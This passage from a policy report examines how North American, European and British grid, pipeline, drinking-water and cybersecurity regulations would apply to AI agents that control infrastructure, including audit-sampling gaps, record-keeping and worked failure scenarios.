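These terms still depend on the vendor being honest. Cryptographic proof that an answer came from a particular model would be stronger evidence, but Chauvin and colleagues report that one such method takes several minutes per proof for a model with 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. That is far too slow for an agent that acts every five seconds, though a vendor could produce proofs for a random sample of answers afterwards.

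A small utility has little power to negotiate any of this with a large AI company. It can get most of the benefit by running an open-weight model on its own computer, where it can hash the weights and decide when to update. If it needs a hosted model, the safer choice is to assume that the model may change at any time and rely on the run-time checker to show that each action stays within the operating limits, because the checker's logic doesn't depend on which model proposed the action. If the checker can't show this, the hosted agent should stay in advisory mode.

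## How grid reliability rules would apply to an agent

North American grid standards regulate companies, not software. A company that lets an agent switch its lines is responsible for the result, as it would be if an employee had switched them.

### Who writes and enforces the standards

Grid reliability rules in the United States are based on section 215 of the Federal Power Act, which Congress added in 2005. The section lets FERC certify one organisation to write and enforce reliability standards, subject to FERC's approval, as the commission explains in a February 2026 order. FERC chose NERC. Once FERC approves a standard, the owners, operators and users it covers must follow it. Six Regional Entities, including Texas RE and ReliabilityFirst, do most of the monitoring and enforcement. In Canada, provincial authorities decide which standards apply and when they take effect.

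NERC registers organisations by what they do, such as operating transmission lines or balancing supply and demand. *Comments of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation*, which NERC sent to the US energy department in April 2024, reports over 1,800 registered entities and over 100 standards. NERC does not register vendors for selling or hosting an agent, so the standards normally affect them only through their contracts with operators.

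The bulk power system excludes local distribution, so a company whose agent controls voltage on neighbourhood feeders would mostly answer to a state regulator.

### The standards for real-time operation

| Subject | Standards | Mainly binding on | Main duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transmission operations | TOP-001-6 | Transmission operators | Monitor the grid and act when it exceeds a limit |
| Operating data | TOP-003-7 | Transmission operators, balancing authorities and their data suppliers | Specify and supply the data that operators need |
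| Reliability coordination | IRO-001-4, IRO-002-7, IRO-008-3, IRO-009-2 | Reliability coordinators | Watch a wide area and direct others to act |
| Balancing | BAL-001-2, BAL-002-3, BAL-005-1 | Balancing authorities | Match supply to demand and recover after a sudden loss |
| Operator certification | PER-003-2 | All three kinds of control room | Staff real-time positions with certified operators |
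| Quality of monitoring | TOP-010-1(i), IRO-018-1(i) | All three kinds of control room | Deal with bad data and detect failed alarms |

Canadian lists include the same versions of the standards on several of these subjects. *Standards Roadmap Milestone* (2026), from IESO, Ontario's grid operator, includes TOP-001-6. *Reliability Standards*, from NBEUB, New Brunswick's regulator, includes the four reliability coordination standards, and *Mandatory Standards Subject to Enforcement* (2025), from NSUARB, Nova Scotia's regulator, includes the three balancing standards.

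Reliability standards change often enough that a verifier should record a standard's full number, including the version. TOP-003-7 took effect on 1 October 2026, according to ReliabilityFirst's *CMEP Monthly Update Letter* (2026). FERC (2026) had already approved its successor, TOP-003-8, which Texas RE lists as enforceable from April 2029. PJM's *Reliability Compliance Update* (2026) shows another version, TOP-003-9, going to a ballot in summer 2026.

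These standards assume that people run the control room, so in places it is unclear how they apply to an agent. Under NERC's *TOP-001-6*, the company acting as transmission operator must maintain reliability "via its own actions or by issuing Operating Instructions". If an agent opens one of the company's own breakers, that is clearly the company's own action. But NERC's glossary defines an operating instruction as a command from operating personnel. If the agent sends a command to another company's power plant, the plant's owner could argue that it has no duty to obey because no person gave the order. The company can avoid this argument by having a human operator issue such commands, which puts the agent in advisory mode for that part of its work.

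The certification standard, PER-003-2, applies to system operators, whom the glossary defines as individuals, so an agent neither needs a certificate nor can obtain one. Automatic generation control has adjusted power plants every few seconds for decades without one. The standard doesn't specify how much of a certified operator's work an agent can take over before the operator is only nominally in charge.

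The rules on monitoring quality cover the data shown to control room staff. Under TOP-010-1(i), a transmission operator must have criteria for judging real-time data and must show its staff when the data are poor. If the agent gets its readings by a separate route, the transmission operator could meet this duty for every control room screen while the agent acts on a stale value.

### A line over its limit for 41 minutes

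Suppose a closed-loop agent opens a breaker at 14:00 to relieve one line, and the power shifts to a second line. That line now carries 1,060 MW, above its limit of 1,000 MW. Because exceeding this limit could cause cascading outages, it is an Interconnection Reliability Operating Limit (IROL), and the flow must return below it within 30 minutes. The agent does nothing more because it is reading an old measurement of 980 MW. Operators see the alarm at 14:04 but expect the agent to respond. At 14:25 they order a power plant to reduce its output, and the flow falls below the limit at 14:41.

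The transmission operator has violated TOP-001-6, because the line was over its limit for 11 minutes longer than allowed. This is a violation whether the agent, the sensor or the staff were at fault.

The company may also have violated its duty to start its plan for correcting the problem. If the written plan says the agent acts first, the company can argue that the plan was under way from the start. If the plan doesn't mention the agent, the company will struggle to defend waiting 21 minutes. The reliability coordinator also has a duty under IRO-009-2 to make sure someone ends such an exceedance in time, so it could face a separate finding.

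Exceeding an ordinary system operating limit for the same 41 minutes would not automatically be a violation, because TOP-001-6 sets no maximum time for those limits. Compliance would depend mainly on whether the company acted on its plan.

The company's compliance staff would probably report the violation to the Regional Entity. NERC encourages self-reports and gives credit for them when it sets a penalty. Not reporting it would be risky because the reliability coordinator has its own record of the flow. The Regional Entity can also find violations through on-site audits and off-site spot checks. A draft audit worksheet for TOP-001-6 names both methods (NERC, 2020). A spot check looks at a few requirements, while an audit covers many standards and the whole period since the previous audit. Transmission operators, balancing authorities and reliability coordinators face an audit at least every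 three years.

For this event, the Regional Entity would ask for:

- computer logs that show when the line exceeded its limit and for how long
- operators' logs and recordings of their calls
- the written plan and evidence of when staff started it
- the results of the half-hourly grid assessments
- the operators' certificates

The Regional Entity would then judge how serious the violation was, based on the requirement's risk factor and the company's history and cooperation. The risk factor is "high" for the basic duty to maintain reliability. The company must fix the cause and show that it has. Regional Entities close many minor cases without a fine, and most of the others end in a settlement. NERC reviews any penalty and files it with FERC. The penalty takes effect after 30 days unless FERC decides to examine it.

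Congress capped fines at $1 million per violation per day, and FERC's inflation adjustment of January 2025 raised the cap to about $1.58 million. Two violations on one day could therefore cost the company up to about $3.2 million, but the actual penalty would probably be much lower because the law requires it to bear a reasonable relation to the seriousness of the violation. The largest cases involve actual damage, such as the blackout that led Florida Power & Light to agree to a $25 million settlement in 2009, which began after one of the company's engineers disabled protection at a substation.

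### What the evidence leaves out

The logs in this example would show an open breaker, an overloaded line and a late phone call, but not that the agent was reading 980 MW. A company could conclude in good faith that its operators had waited too long, retrain them and leave the faulty data feed in place. The Regional Entity can request more records in an investigation, but only those that exist, and TOP-001-6 does not require the company to keep the agent's inputs, its proposed actions or the version that was running.

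Some of the records that the standard does require need to be kept only briefly. TOP-001-6 requires operators' logs and voice recordings to be kept for at least 90 days, and evidence of the half-hourly assessments for a rolling 30 days. Evidence about an exceeded IROL must be kept for three calendar years. However, a general clause in a standard filed with the Régie de l'énergie (2024), Quebec's energy regulator, lets auditors ask for other evidence covering the whole period since the last audit when the retention period is shorter. NERC uses the same clause in IRO-001-4.

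A company makes about 52,600 half-hourly assessments in three years, and only the last 1,440 fall within the 30-day period. Regional Entities review either all the evidence or a sample of it. If a company has kept every assessment and ten of them show a problem that the agent caused, an auditor who picks 100 at random has about a 2% chance of seeing any of the ten. Sampling is therefore unlikely to find an agent that fails once a year, though it works well for finding a company that routinely skips its assessments.

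Compliance evidence also describes past operation. These operating standards don't require a company to test an agent before putting it in closed-loop mode, state its input domain or report retraining it. NERC's cybersecurity standards do have separate rules on software changes. If an agent comes within 1% of a limit a hundred times without crossing it, there is no violation, and the pattern may go unnoticed.

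The NERC standard PRC-012-2 covers remedial action schemes, which are automatic systems that detect predetermined conditions on the grid and respond, for example by disconnecting a generator when a certain line trips. The owner must get the reliability coordinator's approval before putting a scheme into service or changing how it functions. Planners must re-evaluate each scheme at least every five years, and the owner must test it periodically and analyse each time it operates. This comes close to independent verification, since the reliability coordinator is often a separate organisation from the owner.

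A simple control agent that disconnects one wind farm when one line overloads would probably count as a remedial action scheme under NERC's definition. An agent that chooses from thousands of possible actions may not, because nobody has predetermined the conditions in which it will act. The less predictable agent could then receive less scrutiny before use. NERC could close this gap by extending the definition to any closed-loop software that can reconfigure the grid, without defining AI.

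Planners must already compare their models of the grid with how the grid actually behaved. The current version of the standard that requires this, MOD-033-3, took effect on 1 October 2026. These comparisons would also help a verifier, because proofs, simulations and run-time checkers all depend on a model of the grid. But the standard covers the models that planners use, and an agent may rely on a different one.

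### What NERC has said about AI in the control room

In its April 2024 comments, NERC was fairly enthusiastic about AI. It listed voltage control, congestion management and restoration after an outage among the possible uses. It also suggested that AI, rather than people, could adapt protection settings, and that AI could let less experienced operators do the work of senior ones. NERC called this a preliminary view. The list was based on public material that included slides from 2016 and some AI-generated text, so it is weak evidence of what NERC's engineers would accept on a real grid.

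NERC's white paper on AI in real-time operations, published that November, was more cautious. It said the human operator should have the final say. This fits advisory mode but is harder to apply to an agent that acts every five seconds, unless "final say" only means that the operator can switch the agent off.

The white paper is guidance, so ignoring its advice would not in itself violate a reliability standard. Neither NERC nor FERC appears to have since issued rules for AI in control rooms.

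In its comments, NERC also raised the possibility of using AI to monitor compliance daily, with staff reviewing whatever it flags. That could largely remove the sampling problem, because software can read all 52,600 assessments. Someone would still have to measure how many violations the software misses, just as they would for a run-time checker.

### How data centres are coming under the standards

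Recent action by NERC and FERC on AI has mostly concerned the electricity data centres use, not agents that control the grid, but it shows how a new kind of organisation can come under mandatory standards.

POWER Magazine (2026) reports that on 10 July 2024, a fault on a 230 kV line in the eastern grid led to six successive faults, and data centres with a combined demand of about 1,500 MW dropped off almost at once. Frequency briefly rose to 60.047 Hz. A later NERC review of 26 events in Texas found that cryptocurrency mines could lose between 17% and 95% of their demand within milliseconds of a fault.

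NERC began with voluntary measures. It set up a task force in August 2024 and published white papers in July 2025 and March 2026. In May 2026 it issued a Level 3 alert, its most urgent kind, with seven actions. According to minutes from NERC (2026), the alert went to transmission owners, planners, grid operators and similar bodies, but not to the data centres, which were not registered. A guideline from the same month addressed developers, owners and equipment makers, but it was voluntary, as the law firm Morgan Lewis' *NERC Reliability Guideline Signals Expanded Focus on Reliability Effects from Large Load* (2026) points out.

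FERC made the timetable mandatory on 16 July 2026, when it ordered NERC to file standards for "computational loads" by 31 December, along with criteria for deciding which of their owners or operators to register. NERC must also file a plan for further standards by 1 March 2027. FERC did not set a size threshold or say what the standards should require. *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements as Large-Load Transfers Raise Stability* (Patel, 2026) reports that NERC and PJM sent FERC separate proposals on computational loads in November. NERC's proposed standards become mandatory only if FERC approves them.

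NERC's proposed definition for the standard covers the power demand of servers, storage and networking equipment. A data centre hosting a grid-control agent could therefore come under the new rules because of the power it draws, regardless of what commands the agent sends.

The November 2026 proposals came 28 months after the July 2024 disturbance, even though NERC treated the problem as urgent. FERC acted in response to a record of actual disturbances, with times and megawatts. If an agent caused a similar event, the records that companies now keep might not show that the agent was the cause, so regulators could take much longer to notice a pattern.

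The criteria for registration also fit agents poorly. NERC plans to register computational loads by their physical and electrical characteristics. An agent has none of its own, but NERC could count the equipment the agent controls. Suppose one vendor's agent runs 60 batteries for 60 different owners, and each battery is 15 MW, too small for NERC to register. Together the batteries total 900 MW, and one bad update could make them all discharge at the wrong moment, yet no registered company would be responsible for the whole group.

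Registering the vendor would solve that, and only the vendor can repair the model. FERC would have to accept that the vendor is a user, owner or operator of the bulk power system, because section 215 covers only these. That seems arguable for a vendor that runs a closed-loop agent on its own servers, but weak for one that sells software and has no further role in it. Operators might also start to blame the vendor for their own decisions, such as connecting the agent. Where a registered company uses the agent, it would be simpler to require that company to declare the agent and keep its records, which needs no new kind of registration.

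### Europe and Great Britain

The EU's system-operation guideline, Regulation 2017/1485, is binding law despite its name. Transmission operators must keep the grid within its security limits and test it against possible failures at least every 15 minutes, twice as often as in North America. It also requires them to train and certify their control-room staff. The regulation has no separate rules for AI, so RTE remains responsible for what its zonal controller does. National regulators enforce these duties, and EU law requires that they have the power to fine a transmission operator up to 10% of its annual turnover.

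Ofgem, Britain's energy regulator, published *Ethical AI use in the energy sector (version 2)* (2026) on 13 May. It is good-practice guidance and doesn't replace licence conditions or other law. Ofgem states in it that a breach resulting from the use of AI is still a breach, and that using AI does not mitigate it. Ofgem can fine companies up to 10% of turnover, which is £200 million for a company with a turnover of £2 billion. That maximum is far above the maximum NERC could impose for the 41-minute event.

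Ofgem's guidance covers agents only briefly and sets no separate expectations for them. Ofgem cites the growing use of "more advanced and agentic AI systems" as a reason for adding advice on transparency and explanation. The glossary defines AI agents as systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little or no human oversight, and gives sending instructions to physical equipment as an example.

Ofgem's short section on physical systems is more useful. Its examples include AI that controls batteries or dispatches energy to keep the grid stable. Ofgem warns that a malfunction could shut down equipment and start a cascade. It recommends guardrails that keep the system in a safe state, training so that operators can recognise a malfunction and intervene, and monitoring, possibly by an independent system. It also expects records that explain the basis of AI decisions, with enough detail, where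 necessary, for others to review the inputs. A company that followed this advice would probably have kept the 980 MW reading that could be missing from the North American records.

Ofgem's guidance is too sweeping in stating that AI systems, such as neural networks, cannot be fully tested or completely explained. That is true of a large language model, but a solver can check a small voltage controller over its entire input domain. A company could use Ofgem's statement as an excuse for not attempting a feasible proof.

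Ofgem also asks for "robust independent challenge" of how a company governs its AI, but accepts that this can come from the company's own board or management. Such internal challenge would not be independent verification, because the company operates the agent. In the same document, Ofgem said it would ask the industry in summer 2026 for views on AI assurance.

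## How pipeline and drinking-water rules would apply to an agent

US pipeline rules cover control rooms in more detail than the grid standards do, but most of that detail concerns the human controller. Drinking-water rules focus on water quality and leave most decisions about control to the utility. The pipeline rules are a poor fit for a control agent, and the drinking-water rules barely cover one.

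### Control-room rules written for people

PHMSA, the federal pipeline safety regulator, has control room rules in two nearly identical sections of the federal code, 49 CFR 192.631 for gas and 49 CFR 195.446 for oil and other hazardous liquids. PHMSA issued them as *Pipeline Safety Control Room Management/Human Factors* (2009), and they still deal mainly with human factors.

eCFR's *Transportation of Natural and Other Gas by Pipeline* defines a controller as a "qualified individual" who monitors and controls a pipeline through SCADA and is accountable for its remote operation. A control room is a centre "staffed by personnel". An agent therefore can't be a controller, however well it runs the pumps.

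The rules cover only operators that have a controller working in a control room. If a company let an agent run its whole pipeline and removed the last controller, it could argue that the rules no longer applied. PHMSA would probably reject that argument, and most companies would keep a controller to supervise the agent anyway. Since 24 April 2026, operators have had a formal procedure for asking PHMSA to settle uncertain points like this one (Hainline, Olenchuk and Kim, 2026, *PHMSA Issues Multiple Rulemakings*). PHMSA must post requests for interpretation on its website so that outsiders can comment.

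The table lists the main duties, which also appear in the hazardous-liquids section, eCFR's *Control room management*. The last column shows how a careful company could adapt each duty to an agent, though the rules don't require this.

| Duty | Assumes a person? | How to adapt it to an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Define the controller's role in normal, abnormal and emergency conditions | Yes | State what the agent may do and when a controller takes over |
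| Record shift changes and handovers | Yes | Log every handover between agent and controller |
| Check SCADA displays against field equipment after changes | Partly | Check the agent's inputs too |
| Limit working hours and allow for eight hours' sleep | Yes | Apply it to the agent's supervisor |
| Review alarms and find disabled or forced readings | Partly | Check continuously |
| Coordinate pipeline changes with the control room | Partly | Count retraining and software updates as changes |
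| Train for abnormal conditions, with a simulator or tabletop exercise | Yes | Test the agent in simulation, with a pass mark |
| Test the communication plan for manual operation every year | Yes | Include a sudden loss of the agent |
| Keep records that demonstrate compliance | No | Add the agent's inputs, proposals and version |

When a technician adds or moves field equipment, the company must confirm that each affected reading on the screen matches the device. As with the grid's rules on monitoring quality, a company can pass this check while its agent acts on bad data. Suppose a new pressure transmitter reports in bar and the old one reported in psi. The display software converts 69 bar to 1,000 psi, so the screen is right and the check succeeds. The agent gets its data by another route, without the conversion, so it reads the 69 as psi, concludes that the line is nearly empty and speeds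 up the pumps.

The alarm duties are more useful. At least once each calendar month, the company must identify safety-related readings that staff have taken out of service or replaced with a manual value for longer than the maintenance required. An agent could easily mistake a manual value for a live measurement. Because consecutive monthly checks can fall on 1 May and 30 June, a manual value could mislead the agent for almost two months. The SCADA system would need to flag manual values to the agent immediately.

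The company must also check every year that controllers have enough time to analyse and react to alarms. This duty could limit advisory mode, since approving a fast agent's recommendations would use up that time.

The duties on changes have a larger gap. They cover physical changes to equipment or configuration and, for gas pipelines, significant changes to the hydraulics. For liquid pipelines, PHMSA also adopts part of an industry standard on control-room changes. A company could argue that retraining an agent isn't a physical change, even though it can alter how the whole line runs.

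Smaller gas operators have far fewer duties. A control room that handles only distribution to fewer than 250,000 customer connections, or only transmission without a compressor station, must follow only the provisions on fatigue, submitting procedures and keeping records. At a gas utility with 200,000 connections, the display, alarm, change and training duties in this section don't apply, and the main remaining duty, which covers fatigue, is irrelevant to an agent.

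### Relief valves and leak detection

Pipelines also have protection that doesn't depend on the controller's judgement. A relief valve opens when pressure gets too high, and a monitor valve takes over if the main regulating valve fails. Federal rules require operators to inspect and test such devices at least once each calendar year, and at least twice for some highly volatile liquids. A mechanical relief valve is a good check on an agent because it works even if every computer in the control room gives wrong output.

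A gas transmission operator must also report to PHMSA within five days when pressure exceeds the legal maximum by more than the margin allowed for these devices to act. These reports are evidence of what happened on the pipeline, but they omit near misses, so an agent could repeatedly rely on the monitor valve to stay within the margin without triggering a report.

Leak detection is less independent of the agent. Hazardous-liquid pipelines must have an effective leak detection system, and many use software that compares measured flows and pressures with a model. That software often reads the same meters the agent would. An agent that adjusts the pumps every few seconds may also keep the pressure fluctuating, which makes a small leak harder to distinguish. If engineers then raise the alarm threshold to avoid false alarms, the line loses some protection. A verifier could test this by withdrawing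 a known amount of liquid while the agent is running and timing the alarm.

### What pipeline inspectors look at

PHMSA inspects management systems, procedures, facilities and construction, and relies heavily on state agencies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *DOT's Federal Pipeline Safety Program* (2025). To check a relief valve, an inspector can read the test records, compare the setting with the pipeline's limit and watch a test. For leak detection, the inspector can ask how the operator chose the alarm thresholds and what happened in the last test. Inspectors could ask similar questions about an agent, but the control-room rules don't require the operator to have tested it.

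World Pipelines reported in July 2025 that PHMSA had made control-room management one of its first published inspection priorities. Texas alone had 199 operators with control rooms that June, according to *Control Room Management Outline* (Herrin, 2025), written for the state regulator.

States also collect information by questionnaire. In its *Request for specific information* (2025), the Minnesota Office of Pipeline Safety told every operator of a pipeline within the state to complete an online form by the end of February 2026. A state could use a similar form to ask whether any software sends commands without a controller's approval. The answers would be unverified, but they would give inspectors a list of agents to examine, which they now lack.

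Critics doubt that PHMSA acts early enough. Truthout's *Federal Pipeline Regulator Rarely Enforces Safety Rules, New Analysis Shows* describes a study by a business network and a University of Michigan law clinic. The study found that over 16 years, with 10,024 recorded incidents, PHMSA issued only 50 notices of proposed safety orders, which it can use to make an operator deal with a risk. It issued only seven of them before a failure had occurred. These notices are one of several enforcement tools, so comparing them with total incidents exaggerates PHMSA's inactivity. But the study suggests that a verifier shouldn't count on PHMSA to step in before an agent causes an accident.

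Maximum fines for pipeline violations are lower than those for grid violations. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Section-by-Section Analysis of the PIPELINE Safety Act of 2025* (2026), PHMSA can impose up to $272,926 for a violation and about $2.7 million for a related series. The bill would raise these limits to $400,000 and $4 million.

### False pressure readings before the San Bruno explosion

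On 9 September 2010, a gas transmission pipeline belonging to Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) burst in San Bruno, California. Eight people died and the fire destroyed 38 homes. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates such accidents, traced the pressure increase before the rupture to electrical work at a terminal about 39 miles upstream.

During that work, some pressure transmitters lost power and sent false low readings, so the automatic controllers fully opened the regulating valves. More than 60 alarms appeared in the control room within seconds. The monitor valves limited the pressure, but it still rose to about 386 psi at San Bruno, and a defective weld from 1956 ruptured. PG&E took 95 minutes to stop the gas.

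The terminal had no AI agent, but one that relied on the same transmitters could have made the same mistake. To explain its decision, investigators would have needed the exact pressure value the agent received and any warning that the value was unreliable. The decision would look reckless if the log contained only the valve commands, but reasonable if it contained only the low readings.

Investigators would also have needed a simultaneous reading from a sensor with a separate power supply to show that the first value was false. A record of the transmitters' power supply would help show whether the agent had enough information to notice the error. PHMSA's control-room rules require records that demonstrate compliance, but they don't specify any of these records.

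The San Bruno case also shows that an agent could respect a pipeline's legal limit and still burst the pipe. The pressure stayed below the line's legal maximum of 400 psi. PG&E's records described the section that burst as seamless pipe, but it had a defective welded seam. A verifier who compared the pressure with the limit would have found no violation.

PHMSA later required gas transmission operators to reconfirm the maximum pressure of certain pipelines, including many with inadequate records. Under the eCFR text, operators must finish half the affected mileage by 3 July 2028 and generally all of it by 2 July 2035. The Senate bill would temporarily stop PHMSA from requiring reconfirmation where an operator has suitable records of earlier tests, but would not change the deadlines. Until an operator has confirmed a limit, a verifier should treat it as an assumption and ask for the evidence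 behind it.

### PHMSA's position on AI

We found no statement by PHMSA from 2025 or 2026 on AI agents in pipeline control. It issued 40 proposed and final rules on 24 April 2026, and none of the ones Hainline and colleagues list changes the control-room sections. One of the proposals would let operators patrol pipeline routes with drones and satellites, so PHMSA is willing to accept new technology for specific tasks.

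PHMSA could clarify its position on agents without a new rule by adding an answer to its *Control Room Management Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2018), which explains how PHMSA applies the existing rules in particular situations. This would help companies that want to comply, but PHMSA would still need a rule to create a new duty.

Congress may provide another route. The Senate bill would renew a programme for testing new safety methods, provided they are as safe as the current requirements. It would also have PHMSA invite proposals for alternative technologies. An agent might qualify under either provision, although the committee's summary of the bill's modernisation measures doesn't mention AI or control rooms. In July 2026 a House committee approved its own pipeline safety bill, a step towards negotiations between the two chambers (Picon, 2026, *Committee approves bipartisan pipeline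 safety bill*).

In Canada, Western Standard's *Smith says Alberta is looking to Saudi Aramco's AI technology* reports that Alberta's premier asked the province's energy regulator to hire a specialist to study AI for pipeline safety. Her examples, predicting corrosion and finding leaks, concern maintenance. A system that recommends inspecting a pipe is much easier to check than one that sets the pipe's pressure.

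### Drinking water: regulation through the states

The Safe Drinking Water Act of 1974 requires the EPA to set national standards, but states can take over enforcement if their own rules are at least as strict. Every state except Wyoming has done so. A company that wants to install the same agent in ten states may therefore have to deal with ten regulators, each with its own procedures for approving changes to a treatment plant.

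States license the people who run waterworks. The EPA's 1999 guidelines for these licensing programmes call for a certified operator to be available on every shift, and for all operating staff who make process-control decisions that affect public health to be certified. An agent that chooses the chlorine dose makes such decisions but can't take the certification exam. States would probably treat it like existing automatic dosing equipment, for which a licensed operator remains responsible. However, the operator's exam may not have covered how to tell whether a neural network is working properly.

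Monitoring in the rest of the system relies mainly on samples. The number increases with the population served, so a system serving 1,000 people normally takes one sample a month for coliform bacteria, while the largest systems take at least 480. For most contaminants, only a state-certified laboratory may analyse compliance samples, so the check is partly independent, although the waterworks usually collects the samples.

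The requirement to use an outside laboratory has exceptions for chlorine, turbidity and pH, which anyone acceptable to the state may measure. In practice, this usually means the waterworks' own staff and instruments. An agent would control these quantities most directly, so they are the ones a verifier would most want an outside laboratory to measure, yet the laboratory is least involved with them.

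Small systems have even less data. A surface-water system serving up to 500 people may test the chlorine level of the water entering its network once a day instead of monitoring it continuously, so it would probably miss a drop that lasts a few hours.

Waterworks that filter surface water send the state a report every month. For chlorine, the report gives each day's lowest reading and the time and length of any period below the legal minimum. It does not identify who or what chose the dose. An analyser that records a value every five minutes produces 8,640 readings in a 30-day month, and the state normally receives 30 of them.

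Suppose two plants each report a lowest reading of 0.5 mg/l every day. A skilled operator runs one of them. At the other, an agent tried three times to cut the dose too far, and an operator stopped it each time. The two monthly reports would be identical, and both plants would be in compliance.

The EPA regulates some aspects of treatment directly, and some states may require approval before a plant hands control of its dosing to an agent. But once the plant is running, it demonstrates compliance mostly through measurements of the water.

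### Sanitary surveys

A sanitary survey is the closest that US drinking-water rules come to an inspection of the agent. The state, or someone it approves, visits the system and reviews eight subjects, from the water source to the operator's compliance with state requirements. Because these subjects include pumps and their controls, as well as monitoring and data verification, the inspector could ask to see the agent's settings, its log and a test of the fallback.

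Most community systems get a survey at least every three years, or every five if they have an outstanding record. If a vendor retrains an agent every month, 36 versions could run between two surveys. The inspector would see only the latest version in operation and depend on the waterworks' records for the others. Inspectors also have seven other subjects to cover and may know more about wells than about software.

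### England and Wales

The Drinking Water Inspectorate also relies on samples, which the water companies take and accredited laboratories analyse. The companies must assess the risks at each treatment works and in its connected supply system, keep the assessment up to date and report the results to the Inspectorate. This follows the World Health Organization's idea of a drinking-water safety plan, which covers the supply from source to tap.

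Such a plan could easily cover an agent. The company might list the risk that the agent adds too little chlorine because an analyser reads too high. It could name a second analyser and an automatic shutdown as protections, and record a monthly test of the shutdown. An inspector could then ask for the test results before anyone has received unsafe water.

Companies must also notify the Inspectorate of events that pose a significant risk to water quality, even if no sample has failed. The Inspectorate can investigate and require improvements. It might therefore learn that an agent nearly sent untreated water into the network, whereas a US monthly report could omit the incident.

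This approach suits agents better than one that depends mainly on readings, but the company writes the assessment. If the company describes the agent as ordinary automation and lists no specific risks, the inspector may not know what to ask. The approach works partly because a few dozen companies supply nearly everyone in England and Wales, and most of the large ones employ engineers who can write a detailed assessment.

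Drinking-water regulations in the US and in England and Wales contain no specific rules for AI. It is less clear whether the EPA, the Inspectorate or the water industry's associations took a position on AI in plant control in 2025 or 2026.

### Small water systems

The United States has roughly 150,000 public water systems. About 50,000 are community systems, which supply people where they live, and the rest serve places such as schools, factories and campsites. The EPA's counts change slightly every quarter, but community systems are distributed approximately as follows:

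| People served | Number of systems | Share of systems | Share of people served |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 500 | 27,000 | 54% | 1–2% |
| 501 to 3,300 | 13,500 | 27% | 6% |
| 3,301 to 10,000 | 5,000 | 10% | 9% |
| 10,001 to 100,000 | 4,000 | 8% | 36% |
| Over 100,000 | 450 | 1% | 47% |

About four in five community water systems serve 3,300 people or fewer. Many have a single operator, who may work part-time or look after several towns. That operator probably cannot assess a neural network.

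Closed-loop control may also be most attractive to these systems. Advisory mode helps little if the operator visits once a day, because a recommendation made at six in the evening might wait until morning. A large city has staff on duty all night who can approve or reject such a recommendation.

States couldn't easily do the assessments for small water systems. If the operators of one in ten systems serving up to 10,000 people wanted to use an agent, about 4,500 systems would need an assessment. At two weeks of an engineer's time each, the assessments would take roughly 200 engineer-years, and more whenever the agents changed.

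Testing each product once and then making a few simple checks at every site would be cheaper. The EPA already does something similar for membrane filters that remove *Cryptosporidium*. A filter module must pass a challenge test, which measures how well it removes the parasite or a substitute of similar size. Plants can use modules of the same design without repeating that test, but each plant must normally check its own filters for leaks daily and monitor the filtered water continuously.

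For an agent, the shared test could cover the software and its run-time checker, while the daily check could confirm that the software hasn't changed and that the checker still rejects a bad command. An agent's decisions depend on the local tanks, pumps and pipes, whereas a filter removes parasites in much the same way wherever it is installed. Someone would therefore still have to confirm that the agent's model matches the town's network.

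## What cybersecurity rules check and what they leave unchecked

Cybersecurity rules are meant to ensure that only authorised people and software can change a control system. A verifier depends on this, because otherwise the tested agent may not be the one that is running. But an authorised agent can still make unacceptable decisions. Suppose a waterworks' agent logs in with its own credentials, runs the software its vendor signed, and doses so little chlorine that the water leaves with 0.1 mg/l of disinfectant for six hours. The agent passes every access check but breaks the operating limit, which allows a level that low for no more than four hours.

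TSA's *Security Directive Pipeline-2021-02E* (2024) defines a cybersecurity incident as an event that disrupts or endangers computers, or infrastructure they control, "without lawful authority", which excludes a bad decision by an authorised agent. The definition does include events whose cause the company is still investigating, so a pipeline company might treat an unexplained pressure surge as a possible incident. It could then close the case on learning that its own agent caused the surge, although a verifier would want to start investigating at that point.

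A broader US reporting duty will probably use the same test. CISA's proposed rule would give companies in 16 sectors, including energy and water, 72 hours to report a serious cyber incident. The definition quoted in National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) also depends on a lack of lawful authority. The rule went to the White House budget office for review on 1 October 2026. Companies have no duty to report under it until the final version takes effect, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026).

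### NERC's critical infrastructure protection standards

NERC's cybersecurity standards, known as CIP, are mandatory for the bulk power system and more detailed than most. The table shows what the main ones would require of a company that installed an agent.

| Standard | Demand on the company | What it leaves unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| CIP-002 | Classify the agent's computers by their possible effect on the grid | How likely the agent is to make a bad decision |
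| CIP-005 and CIP-007 | Control remote access, accounts and patches; log logins | Whether a command from a valid account is right |
| CIP-010 | Record the installed software; authorise and check changes | Whether a new version stays within operating limits |
| CIP-013 | Manage vendor risks and verify that software is genuine | Whether a genuine update is a good one |
| CIP-015 | Monitor traffic inside the protected network | A normal-looking command with a wrong value |

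Classification comes first because it determines how many of the other duties apply. Under the long-standing definition, a device is covered if its failure or misuse would affect the reliable operation of the grid within 15 minutes. A closed-loop agent that switches transmission lines would clearly qualify, but an advisory tool that prepares the next day's schedule might not, even if operators accept nearly all its recommendations. Covered systems are then rated high, medium or low impact. Large control centres are usually rated high or medium, while a single battery plant is usually rated low and has far fewer duties.

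CIP-010 comes closest to the re-verification that an agent needs. For high- and medium-impact systems, the company keeps a baseline that lists the operating system, installed software, open network ports and security patches. It must authorise any change to the baseline and check that the change hasn't weakened the security controls. For high-impact systems, it must also normally test the change first, and must look for unauthorised changes at least every 35 days.

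Retraining an agent may not change its CIP-010 baseline. The company can replace the file of weights without changing the version number of the program that runs the neural network, and it could argue that the weights are data rather than software. Even if they count as software, the required test concerns security controls, so a retrained agent that overloads lines twice as often as the old one would pass if its ports, accounts and logging still worked. A company could easily add a hash of the weights to the baseline and the verifier's hidden emergency scenarios to the test, but CIP-010 requires neither.

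The supply-chain and monitoring standards have similar gaps. A vendor's digital signature shows that an update is genuine, but not whether the vendor trained the agent on bad data. FERC approved CIP-015 in June 2025, and it will apply to larger control centres from October 2028. The standard should help companies detect intruders already inside the network, and it might also flag an agent that suddenly sends ten times as many commands. But a command to set a generator to 480 MW looks much like one to set it to 430 MW, and only someone who knows the state of the grid can tell which would overload a line.

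### What FERC approved in March 2026

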